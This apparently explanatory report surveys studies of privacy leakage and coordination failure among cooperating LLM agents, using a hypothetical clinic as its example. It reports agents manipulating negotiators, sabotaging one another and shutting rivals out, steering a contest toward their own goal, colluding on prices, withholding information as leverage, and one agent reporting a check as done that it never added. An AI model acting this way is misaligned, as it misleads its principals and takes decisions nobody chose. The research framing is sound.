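| Where a protected field appeared | Single agent, all scenarios | Two agents, all scenarios | Two agents, benign scenarios |
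|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% | 26.6% |
| Messages between agents | (none) | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| Shared memory | (none) | 46.7% | 46.4% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% | At least 69.3% |

Leaks were about as common in the benign half as overall, so attacks don't explain the high rates. The pair's final outputs leaked less than the single agent's. This may be an effect of the prompts, since the coordinator started from a more structured version of the task. Most of the pair's leaks were in its messages and memory, which a single agent lacks.

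El Yagoubi and colleagues write that an audit of final outputs alone would miss 41.7% of violations. That percentage is a share of all traces. In 2,076 of the 4,979 traces, the output was clean but a message or the memory contained a leak. These are about three fifths of the traces that leaked anywhere, so the audit would miss more than the 41.7% figure suggests. In healthcare, 62.4% of all traces had a clean output and a leak elsewhere.

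The five models tested all date from 2024, and their leakage rates varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in the messages of 28.1% of its traces, and Mistral Large in 96.2%. Two smaller benign tests in the same study found internal leakage of only about 30%. The study's explanation is that the full set included attacks, but attacks can't explain the gap if the benign half of that set leaked at 69.3%. The choice of tasks probably matters more.

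A trace also counts as a leak if it discloses even one forbidden field. If a scenario has 26 forbidden fields and each has an independent 4% chance of appearing in a message, about 65% of runs will leak something ($1 - 0.96^{26}$). Real fields don't leak independently, but a leak rate near 70% is compatible with agents that withhold most of the forbidden fields.

### Whether sharing inside one system harms anyone

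The clinic's manager might answer that the intake and scheduling agents both work for the clinic, so over-sharing between them harms nobody. El Yagoubi and colleagues partly accept this, and don't claim that all internal over-sharing breaches confidentiality. They distinguish internal exposure, where an agent merely processes the data; effective leakage, where data crosses a trust boundary without authorisation; and real harm, where an unauthorised party accesses or exploits the data.

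On that scale, the intake agent's message to the scheduling agent is exposure, and the scheduling agent's message to the outside company's billing agent is leakage. The headline rates don't separate the two, because the benchmark treats all unnecessary sharing as unauthorised. The 68.8% therefore mostly measures hazards rather than harm.

The manager still has reason to worry about exposure, because the message may sit in a log for years and the next agent may forward it, as in the example above. El Yagoubi and colleagues also argue that unnecessary internal sharing may break data minimisation laws before any outsider sees the data, though they leave the legal question open. A clinic that trusts all its agents and secures its logs could reasonably accept some exposure between them, but it has much less reason to accept exposure in anything the billing company's agent can read.

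### Conversations that draw information out

In the clinic's handoff, the agent had nothing to gain from mentioning the antidepressants. Private information is harder to protect when sharing it would help with the task. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 negotiations among three to seven agents, with no attacker, in which each agent has secrets that bear directly on the deal. In one negotiation over a renewable energy plan, a public commissioner's agent must conceal that a new data centre will soon raise demand. When another agent proposes a 36-month timetable, the commissioner's agent objects that a "new mega project" is coming.

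| Model | Private facts leaked without a list of secrets | Leaked when told what to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |

The summary of the *MAGPIE* paper gives GPT-5's leak rate as 35.1% with explicit instructions, but the detailed results show that this is the rate without them. Most of the leaks were hints like the one about the mega project. With instructions, GPT-5 fully disclosed 5.0% of its secrets and partly disclosed another 20.0%. The agents also had conflicting interests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used manipulation in 38.2% of cases, so some of these runs are a poor model of agents that mean to help. The runs still show that it is hard to argue for something without revealing why one wants it.

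Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, studied friendlier conversations. They set up 4,410 combinations of two user profiles and a task, such as talking to a landlord or a psychiatrist. Each agent knew its own user's personal details. Dialogues had one or six turns, and the study tested only small open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

The best-known result is that leakage rises up to threefold between one turn and six, but the threefold rise comes from a single model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which leaked about 1.6% of the details it should have withheld in one turn and 4.9% in six. Leakage stayed flat in a larger model from the same family, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed under 1% at both lengths. For most models, the leakage rate per turn was highest in the first turn or two and then fell. Long conversations leak more in total because the disclosures from each turn add up.

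Sharma and colleagues also found that the models that did their tasks more fully leaked more. In the six-turn dialogues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct shared about 46% of what the task required and 4.7% of what it should have withheld, while Llama 3.1 8B shared about 25% and 0.8%. They describe this coupling as a structural feature of current agents, which seems too strong a claim to base on seven small models from two families. An agent that says little will share little of either kind of information regardless of its judgement, so part of the pattern may reflect how much each model says.

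Agents may also learn from one another that sharing is normal. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, ran 2,533 agents on a simulated discussion site for 25 simulated days. Each agent held the private details of a fictional user. In one thread, a few early replies to a neutral question included names, ages and employers, and later agents added family history that nobody had requested. Agents were several times more likely to disclose private details after seeing another agent do so (the paper gives both 5.1 and 8 times). The calculation accounts for the general rate of disclosure, but some threads probably invite personal stories from everyone, so imitation may explain only part of the increase.

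### One patient's data in another patient's session

The second route to accidental disclosure doesn't require an over-long handoff. Suppose the intake agent writes in the shared notes, "Karim Haddad: Thursdays at 8:00, addiction counselling." The note is useful because the scheduling agent has to reserve the slot. Three weeks later, another patient asks for Thursday at 8:00. The scheduling agent looks up why the slot is taken and replies, "That's Mr Haddad's counselling hour, but I can offer you 10:00."

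In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues call this context leakage, which occurs when data that a system processes for one principal surfaces in another principal's context. They trace it partly to training, since developers train most language models to talk with one user at a time, which gives the models little practice in tracking who may know what. An agent that serves several people within one context has no reliable record of which facts belong to whom.

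Gupta and colleagues measured this directly in 265 scenarios. In each one, coworkers share a system of agents, everybody cooperates, and the task can be solved correctly without revealing anything inappropriate. Each fact has two labels, one for whether the task calls for it and one for which users may see it. The second label marks the disclosure in the counselling example as inappropriate, because the scheduling agent may well need to know about Haddad's slot, but the other patient isn't allowed to know.

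Shared memory mostly shifted leaks from the agents' messages to the memory itself. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model and one agent per user, adding private and shared memory led agents to ask one another fewer questions. Under the strictest privacy prompt, the share of inappropriate facts in their messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%. But facts now reached the wrong users through the memory, and the share of restricted facts that reached them rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0% across the different privacy prompts. The memory also made the agents considerably better at finding the facts they needed, so a firm that looked only at its agents' work and messages would see both improve.

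### What newer models do

Gupta and colleagues compared one agent that sees everything with a group of peers that each start with only their own user's data. The models they tested include some of the strongest available in late 2026. All the agents had a strong instruction to protect privacy, and none of those in the table had a memory.

| Model | Arrangement | Inappropriate facts shared | Needed facts gathered | Tasks done correctly |
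|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | One agent | 40.3% | 98.7% | 83.3% |
| | Peers | 11.4% | 67.5% | 71.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | One agent | 19.3% | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| | Peers | 11.9% | 69.4% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One agent | 24.8% | 97.0% | 73.7% |
| | Peers | 9.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| Kimi K3 | One agent | 36.5% | 97.9% | 78.5% |
| | Peers | 19.7% | 55.4% | 57.8% |

These percentages are shares of facts, so they aren't comparable with El Yagoubi and colleagues' shares of runs. A fact counts as leaked if an agent disclosed it in any of three attempts, including while gathering material for its answer. Newer models seem to leak less. Among peer agents, Kimi K2.5 shared 47.5% of the inappropriate facts and its successor K3 shared 19.7%. Still, with every combination of model and arrangement, the system leaked something or failed to find a fact it needed in at least 79.6% of runs.

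The peers shared less partly because they shared less information overall, as the column of needed facts shows. So a team can be more private than one agent that sees everything. The danger for the clinic comes from letting separate agents all read a common store, which gives up much of the advantage of separating them.

When GPT-5.6 Sol worked as a single agent, it shared only 0.2% of the personal facts that had nothing to do with the task. It shared 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but weren't, and 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact that the task did need. For instance, an agent can say that someone is "unavailable from 10 to 11" but shouldn't add "for a medical appointment". The antidepressants in the clinic's handoff are a detail of this kind. The model has apparently learned not to share irrelevant secrets, but it often misjudges those that seem useful.

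Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, found much the same with single agents that work across email, documents and calendars. They ran 936 tasks with no attacker, but worded the instructions to encourage over-sharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. Claude Opus 5 leaked something in 32.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4%. On average, the agents leaked credit card details in 17.1% of cases and personal preferences in 84.7%. Repeating each task five times raised an agent's leakage rate by 4 to 19 percentage points, which matters for a clinic that books the same kind of visit every day. Each task involved only one agent, so these leaks fall outside the definition of harm from interaction, but an agent that over-shares with a colleague by email will probably also over-share when it hands work to another agent.

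### Harmless fragments that reveal a secret when joined

The third route is combining fragments of information, which is how the billing company could learn of Okafor's HIV through a shared patient number. Banning such numbers from the notes wouldn't prevent this, because fragments can be linked without them. Suppose the calendar shows that Okafor sees Dr Lindqvist every three months, the clinic's website lists Dr Lindqvist as its HIV specialist, and the insurer's rules mention a quarterly blood test for people on HIV drugs. The billing agent can read all three, and anyone who combines them can guess the diagnosis even though no agent has disclosed it.

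Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, call this compositional privacy leakage. In their example, one agent knows which customer number bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, a second knows which name goes with which number, and a third holds the insurance claims. A questioner who asks all three can work out that a customer called John has no diagnosed heart condition but worries that he might have one. None of the agents holds that fact. Formally, the secret $s^*$ is a function of everything the questioner has accumulated:

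$$s^* = g(S^A)$$

Here $S^A$ contains the questioner's background knowledge and all the answers so far. An agent that judges each answer by itself never sees $S^A$.

The 119 test scenarios contained both secrets and harmless conclusions to discover. When the agents holding the data only reasoned step by step about each question, Qwen3-32B kept the secret in 31.1% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34.1% and GPT-5 in 70.5%. All three models date from 2025, and GPT-5's higher rate suggests that stronger models may notice more disclosure risks.

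The questioner in this test is an adversary, and Patil and colleagues give it a correct plan of which agents to ask and in what order, to estimate the most that could leak if planning were no obstacle. The experiment therefore does not measure how often a well-meaning agent would happen to ask the right questions. It does show that agents that each hold a harmless piece of information often fail to see what it will reveal when combined with the others. They would have the same difficulty whatever the questioner's intent.

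Agents with no harmful intent also have plenty of reasons to combine data. In the harmless half of the scenarios, the questioner had to combine answers in the same way, for instance to flag a redundant insurance claim, and with step-by-step reasoning it succeeded in about two thirds of cases. The clinic doesn't need a questioner, because its notes agent's job is to combine scattered remarks into one summary per patient. If the agent writes "quarterly HIV review, next visit Tuesday", it states the inference outright in a summary the billing company can read.

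Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics, deals with accumulation much better. It applies to procedures that add random noise to their answers. A procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible answers $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

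A small $\varepsilon$ means that the answers would look almost the same with or without Okafor's record. The losses then follow a known rule. If the clinic publishes $k$ such answers with losses $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_k$, the combined loss is at most their sum:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} \le \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_k$$

If the clinic publishes three noisy counts of its HIV patients, each with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the total $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.3. Okafor's presence in the data can then change the probability of any combination of published counts by a factor of at most $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, whatever else the reader knows. The clinic can set a limit on the total $\varepsilon$ in advance and stop publishing counts when it reaches that limit.

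Differential privacy has a rule for adding up the privacy losses from separate releases, but free-text handoffs between agents have no such rule. Two messages that reveal nothing private on their own can do so when combined, so the total disclosure can't be calculated by adding up a loss for each message. Differential privacy also works by adding noise, which suits a clinic's annual statistics far better than its appointments, because a scheduling agent has to know exactly who is coming and when.

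Agents can imitate the budget by keeping a record of what a questioner has already learned. This helps only if the agent can draw the same conclusions from the record that a reader would. Patil and colleagues gave the agents a list of sensitive combinations and then added the history of questions. With GPT-5, the share of secrets kept rose from 75.9% to 92.1%, and harmless requests were almost unaffected. With Qwen3-32B, the share fell from 35.8% to 29.8%.

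### What protection costs in completed tasks

An agent that refuses every request leaks nothing but is also no help, so a remedy needs to be scored on both leakage and helpfulness. The tests below use different models and measures, so it is more useful to compare the two sides of each row than to compare one row with another.

| Remedy | Who tested it, and on what | Privacy, before and after | Work, before and after |
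|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal context: each agent starts with one user's data | Gupta and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% to 9.2% of inappropriate facts shared | 73.7% to 59.3% of tasks correct |
| A filter on messages and memory | El Yagoubi and colleagues, 120 scenarios | 31.5% to 2.4% internal leakage | 78.6% to 73.9% of tasks completed |
| A filter on what a single agent gathers | Gupta and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% to about 6% of inappropriate facts shared | 97.0% to 77.9% of needed facts gathered |
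| A privacy prompt | Sharma and colleagues, small open models | Leakage down by about 60% on average | Almost no change |
| Consulting peers | Patil and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% to 89.9% of secrets kept | 65.9% to 69.7% of harmless requests met |

Privacy prompts are the easiest remedy to apply and the least dependable. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the prompt told each agent to consider the sender, the recipient and the task before including any personal detail. Much of the benefit came from one model, and several others barely changed. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that, on benign tasks, a privacy prompt cut leaks in final outputs from 48% to 19%, but leaks in internal channels only from 31% to 29%. The agents seem to have interpreted the instruction as covering what they tell users. A clinic should still include such a prompt, since it is so easy to add, but should not rely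 on it for handoffs.

The message filter performed best among the remedies that act on handoffs. It masks any field outside the allowed set for that channel before the message arrives. Its list of allowed fields came from the benchmark's answer key, which real filters don't have. The tasks that failed were mostly ones in which the agents legitimately needed to share something. When the researchers instead blocked all sensitive data between agents in a separate set of 50 scenarios, task success dropped to between 35% and 65%. A filter's value therefore depends on how well somebody has worked out what each recipient needs. The clinic is a favourable case because a scheduling agent needs only a few fields, and those rarely change.

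Agents that consult their peers pool their histories of questions and answers before one of them replies, then vote on the reply. A single vote against blocks it. Patil and colleagues compared this with having each agent reason alone about what the questioner might be trying to learn. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lone agents kept more secrets (96.6%), but they became suspicious of innocent requests, and only 52.9% of those succeeded. The vote avoided that problem, but pooling the histories gives every agent fragments it didn't have before, so in the clinic, the billing company's agent would have to stay out of the vote.

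Restricting who can read each memory entry looks more promising for preventing leaks between users than asking agents to be discreet. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) split the record of an agent's work into a reusable part and a protected part, and give each to a separate program that writes to memory. The program that sees the protected part can write only to memory that only its owner can read. With models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at most 0.02% of their checks found a private fact where another user could read it. The agents' task pass rates were also 13 to 16 percentage points higher than those of agents with no memory, because they still shared lessons that weren't private.

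Their private facts were easy to keep private, though. A typical one was a half-completed loan application in a folder of programming work, and Gupta and colleagues found that current models hardly ever share facts so remote from the task. Users' preferences about how to do the work are harder to separate from the task, and these still reached other users' memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks. Haddad's counselling hour resembles these preferences much more than it resembles the loan application.

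Reid and colleagues describe a stricter design in which agents never handle the real values. The intake agent would write "book [patient A] for [reason B]", and an ordinary program would fill in each placeholder only for recipients with permission to see it. The scheduling agent would get the name but not the reason, and the billing agent would get whatever the claim requires. They give no figures for how many more tasks would fail under this design. It would have kept the billing company from learning about the antidepressants, but the company could still notice that Okafor sees an HIV specialist every three months.

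## Coordination failures among agents that mean to help

Agents can also cause harm through coordination failure, in which each agent acts reasonably on its own task but the joint outcome is bad. This can happen even when the agents have exactly the same goal. At the clinic, the usual harm is that patients wait because two agents do the same job and nobody does the other one.

### Two copies and two jobs

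In a common-interest game, all players receive the same payoff as each other for any combination of actions, so no player can gain at another's expense. Suppose a doctor calls in sick and the clinic starts two copies of its scheduling agent. One copy has to find new slots for the doctor's patients and the other has to write to them, but each picks a job without hearing from the other. The morning goes well, and both copies get a payoff of 1, only if they pick different jobs.

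| | Second copy finds slots | Second copy writes to patients |
|---|---|---|
| **First copy finds slots** | 0 | 1 |
| **First copy writes to patients** | 1 | 0 |

The copies have no conflict of interest, but they can succeed in two ways, and nothing in the table favours either one. Two copies of one model with the same instructions tend to follow the same rule. If that rule is "do the most urgent job first", both find slots and score 0 every time, even if they are right about which job is more urgent.

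Choosing at random works better. If each copy finds slots with probability $p$, they end up with different jobs with probability

$$2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If two copies must split two jobs with no way to coordinate, the best they can do is each flip a fair coin, which succeeds half the time. The odds get worse with more copies. If $n$ copies choose at random among $n$ jobs, they cover all the jobs with probability $n!/n^n$, which is about 9% for four copies.

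An agreed label works every time. The clinic can number the two copies and tell both that copy 1 finds the slots. The number has nothing to do with the work and helps only because it differs between the copies.

Copies that notice a collision can also try again. If two copies each choose between two jobs by flipping a fair coin, they have a 7 in 8 chance of splitting the jobs within three tries. Retrying is fine if a collision does no damage, but it doesn't help patients who have already received two contradictory letters.

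### Copies of one model choose alike

Experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026 suggest that copies of a language model often fail to break such ties by themselves, even though models usually pick their words partly at random, which could in principle break them. In one experiment, groups of agents built a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and code store. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop".

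Agents made similar choices in other tasks too. Several agents in a writers' workshop called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When agents had to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

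The job queue was a more serious problem than the duplicate titles, which don't hurt anyone. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Asking often is a reasonable policy for one agent if the others ask rarely, but it stops working when every agent does it. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs would have gone through if the agents had taken turns, so it's hard to say how much they lost.

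A formula from survey statistics gives a sense of how much similarity costs. If the answers of $N$ agents have an average correlation of $\rho$, together they provide as much evidence as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. Thirty agents with a correlation of 0.85 are worth about 1.2. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimated a ceiling of about this size for copies of a small model that debated hard multiple-choice questions. The copies mostly agreed before they had exchanged a word. On mathematics problems with free-form answers they started out less alike, and debate made things worse. Thirty debating copies gave about 1.8 different answers' worth of variety, compared with about 6 when each copy only reconsidered its own answer.

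Mixing models from different developers raised the ceiling, but changing which agents communicated with each other did not. Most of the models were small open ones, so the numbers probably don't apply to current frontier models. Anthropic also expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models. The clinic's agents have different jobs, which helps, but they all run on the same model.

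### Facts that stay with one agent

Agents that reason alike can still know different things, and then the difficulty is sharing what each one knows. Suppose the clinic's four agents must choose a day to close for repairs. All of them know the same three reasons to choose Monday, and each also knows one reason to choose Friday that the others don't. Every agent counts three reasons against one and favours Monday, although together they know four reasons for Friday. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

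Anthropic tested groups of four agents that discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Individual agents knew facts that the others didn't, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent that held all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could reason about the facts. When groups failed, either the agents didn't volunteer what only they knew or the others gave it too little weight, as also happens in groups of people.

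Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter more would help here, but it would hurt elsewhere. In another of the experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied. As that scout lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. The planted liar is an adversary, so this isn't an example of the harm this report covers, but it shows why more trust isn't a complete remedy.

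Agents sometimes fail to coordinate because they never contact each other. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different principals and each kept its own files. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In legal tasks, a lead agent had a directory of colleagues it could write to. It tended to contact them if the task identified which colleague held a missing document, and often contacted nobody otherwise. One agent on an antitrust case reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although a colleague it had never contacted had the report.

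Lead agents that did ask often filed their work before the replies came, especially in larger teams. The study is mainly a catalogue of 20 kinds of failure, and some of its scenarios pit the agents against one another, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. The clinic could easily have the same problem. The intake agent might tell a patient that a referral letter is missing when the billing agent already has it, and the patient may spend a week getting another copy.

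### Three agents, one program and contradictory orders

These agents all had compatible goals, but Anthropic also tested agents with conflicting ones. Three copies of the same model were told to translate one Python program, each into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model, watching each for four hours.

The agents quickly concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to obstruct back. It is easy to see how this follows from three honest orders:

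1. An agent gets an order that is legitimate and doesn't mention anyone else.
2. It does some of the work, then finds that somebody has undone it.
3. A colleague with different orders and a vandal would leave much the same traces. The agent assumes a vandal.
4. It takes steps to protect its work. To the other two agents this looks like an attack, so they do the same.

No step requires an agent that wanted a fight at the start, although by the last one the agents have become adversaries.

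Each run had one of four outcomes: all the agents agreed to a resolution (truce), one agent shut the others out (force), all but one agent gave up (passivity), or the run never settled.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens unresolved |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, sometimes by force first and a truce later |
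| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, sometimes after an earlier ending by force |

Agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that the others might have orders too. Many apologised, cleaned up after themselves and asked for a human to step in. The older models rarely considered what the others were trying to do, and kept escalating.

This is a big improvement, but the principals wouldn't always want a truce. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program run best, and the losers gave up their orders. The agent that wanted Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but still favour Rust. If the clinic's billing and scheduling agents settled their disputes this way, they might adopt a policy on unpaid visits that no person had chosen.

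Agents can also coordinate too well. In a pricing game, three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they colluded, agreeing on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny, which resembles the behaviour of the German petrol stations.

### How teams fail at ordinary work

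Anthropic designed these tests to bring out particular problems. Two larger studies looked at what goes wrong when teams of agents do ordinary tasks such as programming.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined 1,642 records of runs from seven popular toolkits. Their classification, MAST, groups 14 kinds of failure into three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Typical case |
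|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent repeats a finished step, or doesn't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent ignores a colleague's message, or guesses when it should have asked |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | The team hands in a result that nobody has properly tested |

"Misalignment" here means that the agents fail to coordinate with one another, not that they defy their principals. The percentages are shares of the failures in these records, so they don't measure how often teams fail. The runs also used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. Cemri and colleagues improved some of the teams by clarifying roles and adding checks, without changing the model, and they argue that better models alone won't be enough. The experiment supports the view that design matters, but it doesn't show how a better model would have performed with the original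 design.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) compares teams of agents with single agents. Each of its 652 tasks is to add two features to the same open-source software. The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to the same code. In the team version, two agents each add one feature, working on separate copies of the code, and can message each other. The researchers then merge the two results and run tests for both features. In the solo version, one agent adds both features.

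A single GPT-5 agent succeeded on 315 tasks (48%), while a pair succeeded on 183 (28%). With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number fell from 307 to 168. In a small test of 46 tasks, the success rate dropped from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps messaging each other. This reduced clashing edits but didn't make the pairs significantly more successful. One pair agreed on exactly which lines each agent would edit, but still failed because they had never discussed what values the code should use.

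The researchers read 50 failed runs closely to find the causes:

- **Expectation (42%):** one agent explained its plan clearly, and the other carried on as if that work would not exist.
- **Commitment (32%):** an agent didn't do what it had promised. One announced that it would add a check at particular lines and later reported success, but the merged code didn't contain the check.
- **Communication (26%):** messages were vague or late, or a direct question got no answer.

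So in most of these runs the message itself wasn't the problem. Khatua and colleagues hypothesise that training may be part of the cause. It may teach a model to doubt claims it can't verify, which is sensible with a stranger but unhelpful with a partner whose copy of the code it can't see.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks behind the original scores because they were broken. Broken tasks would lower scores for both single agents and pairs, so they may explain some of the low scores, but they don't obviously explain the gap between the two. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, one agent succeeded 26 times and an ordinary pair 13 times.

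### When more agents help

Teams do much better when the work splits into parts that don't depend on one another. In Anthropic's experiment, 45 agents hunted for security flaws, and if one agent missed a flaw, the others' work didn't suffer. With Mythos Preview as the model, the group found 266 flaws, while a set of agents working separately found 21. The group used about four times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), and about half of its finds were in places where the separate agents weren't looking. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both lists, so using both methods was worthwhile.

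Building the fantasy game was different because each agent needed the others' code. As the groups grew from 10 agents to 80, the share of proposed changes merged into the shared version fell, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, those two models proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, and left most of them open. This is partly because larger groups have many more pairs of agents whose changes could clash. A group of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 10 agents form 45 pairs and 80 agents form 3,160.

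*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when a team of agents does better than a single agent, using 260 combinations of model, task and team structure and giving teams and single agents similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent because its members could research different sources in parallel. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent.

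They also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent solved more than about 45% of a task set. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, so the threshold is at best a rule of thumb. Later work fits the general pattern. In *TeamBench* (2026), which forces agents into separate roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 percentage points with a team, while the stronger Opus 4.7 gained 2.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4.4. A model that does well alone has less room to improve and more to lose from a muddled handoff.

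A team's performance depends on its size as well as its agents' ability. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises and then falls as a team grows, while the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of agents. The best size depends on the task. In logic and abstract algebra, Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, did markedly worse with eight agents than with one.

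### Whether better models will solve it

The best evidence that agents will coordinate without prior contact comes from games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had models write programs to play cooperative games, then paired programs from separate runs. This is the problem of the two scheduling agents on a larger scale, since there are many good ways to play and partners must use the same one.

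One of the games is Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a kitchen. In one layout, the partners have to establish a convention while they play. Programs trained the usual way, by playing with copies of themselves, scored 145 with the partner they had trained with and −81 with a stranger. Programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote scored 174 and 172. Earlier research with models of GPT-5.2's generation had found failures even in simple games. Progress since then has come mostly from better models rather than from the new algorithms many researchers expected it to require.

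This is impressive, but the games remove much of what makes the clinic hard. The models were given the full rules, told they would have a partner, and explicitly instructed to get along with partners they had never met. In Overcooked V2, each program could also tell which of the two roles it had, so it had the label that the scheduling agents lacked. An agent in the clinic may not know that another agent is working on the same slot.

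Results from messier settings are mixed. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of team planning, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 performed fairly steadily as teams grew, while weaker models got worse. In the fantasy game, newer Claude models merged most of their changes. But Anthropic found that with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, very little of the code in each agent's files came from other agents, so they had avoided conflict by hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in that experiment, shared a lot of code and still got it merged. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate doesn't mean a good product.

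Working separately is a good strategy when the task allows it, and the clinic should probably prefer it. But when agents work separately, a low rate of conflict is only weak evidence that they can coordinate. The same model might do badly on a job that it can't divide.

More capable models aren't necessarily more willing to help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a game where each needed information that others held. Sharing carried no penalty, and the instructions told every copy to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, another strong model, reached 79%. o3's written reasoning was full of bargaining, including plans to withhold information as leverage, although the game offered nothing to bargain for.

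Yadav and colleagues found no correlation between ability and performance, but they tested only eight models, all from 2025, and could easily have missed one. Their method also doesn't cleanly separate unwillingness from incompetence. When software sent all the requests automatically, o3-mini's result fell from 50% to 17%, which they attribute to withholding. Yet o3-mini had answered about 95% of requests when the agents sent their own, so the large number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. The evidence that o3 withheld is stronger, because its reasoning also suggests withholding.

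Better models will probably fix much of the miscoordination among agents that know about one another and share a goal. Mythos 5's results on hidden profiles and truces are much better than those of slightly older models. Progress looks less certain when nothing prompts an agent to look for a colleague, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still had that problem in October 2026. Three agents also cannot each move the same program to a different language, however intelligent they are.

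### Roles, shared protocols and rate limits

Giving agents distinct roles is the practical version of numbering the copies. It takes very little effort, but the role has to settle the choice that the agents would otherwise get wrong. Ten agents told to "work on the artwork" can still edit the same file. In the fantasy game, Anthropic tried prompts that prescribed types of team and prompts that made one agent the chief executive, and neither made much difference.

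The successful pairs in *CooperBench* were more specific, naming the files or lines each agent would edit, and both agents confirmed the split. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had clashing edits 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the rest. Agents that plan early may just be better at the task, so this doesn't prove that planning caused the difference, but requiring an early plan takes little effort. Roles can also be too narrow. In the consultancy experiments, agents assigned to financial projections left ethics to others.

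Shared protocols specify what agents must do for one another. Yadav and colleagues added three concrete rules to the general instruction to cooperate: request what you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. GPT-5-mini's output roughly doubled and o3's rose by 83%. A small bonus for sharing raised o3's output even more, nearly tripling it. Claude Sonnet 4, which already cooperated, did slightly worse with the bonus.

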